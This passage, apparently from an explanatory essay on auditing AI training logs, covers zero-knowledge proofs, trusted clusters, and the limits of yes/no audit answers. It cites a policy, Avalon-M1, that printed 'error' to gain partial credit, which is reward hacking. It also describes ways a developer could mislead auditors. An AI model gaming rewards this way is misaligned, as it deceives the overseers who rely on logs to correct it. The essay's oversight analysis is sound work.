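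The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, which is its main gap for generated data. It also requires the developer to commit to the dataset before training, whereas with generated data the developer would have to commit at every step. Even if the optimists are right about pretraining, the tutor's auditor would need further research before using such a proof on the tutor's rollouts.

Simpler claims about the log may be practical much sooner. In the researchers' design, proving that a record belongs to a committed log takes about 1,500 equations. Each multiplication and addition in the model takes about 90, and a 9-billion-parameter model does roughly 9 billion of these per token, so proving the computation for one token takes around 800 billion equations. The developer could therefore prove that a record has one turn and no tool calls with a tiny fraction of the computation needed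 to prove which model wrote it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose similar claims about pretraining, for example that the run contained no reinforcement learning, or that a public classifier flagged less than a certain share of the data.

### When only a yes or no leaves the room

It is still useful for the auditor to learn only that no rollout in the tutor's log has more than one turn, but the auditor had to think of the question beforehand. Probably no one would have thought to ask whether Avalon-M1's policy was printing "error" for partial credit, which its developers found by looking through the logs.

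The wording of the question also matters more when nobody reads the data. A developer might record a whole shell session as one turn, or store its tool calls under a different field name. Someone reading ten rollouts would notice this immediately, but a program that counts entries in the usual field would report no problem.

A "no" can also be hard to interpret. A memory bug like the one in Fanucci and El Hassani's software can make honest rollouts fail, and an auditor who sees only the result can't tell whether a bug caused it. The developer could blame a bug for every failure, and the auditor would have no way to dispute this.

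A mistaken "yes" is worse than a mistaken "no", because it gives nobody a reason to investigate. In a trusted cluster, the auditor can test for this by adding 100 invented shell sessions to a copy of the log and confirming that the answer changes. With a zero-knowledge proof, the program that defines the claim needs a similar test, since a valid proof of a badly written claim is still misleading. Neither method covers data that the developer never committed to.

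The two sides can agree to release a little more information. A table of rollout counts by number of turns would reveal almost nothing about the tutor's prompts, and the same is true of the average match rate for each environment. The auditor's staff could also read a few hundred random rollouts inside the room and leave their notes there. They would then know what the policy had been doing, even if their public report contained only the table and their conclusion.
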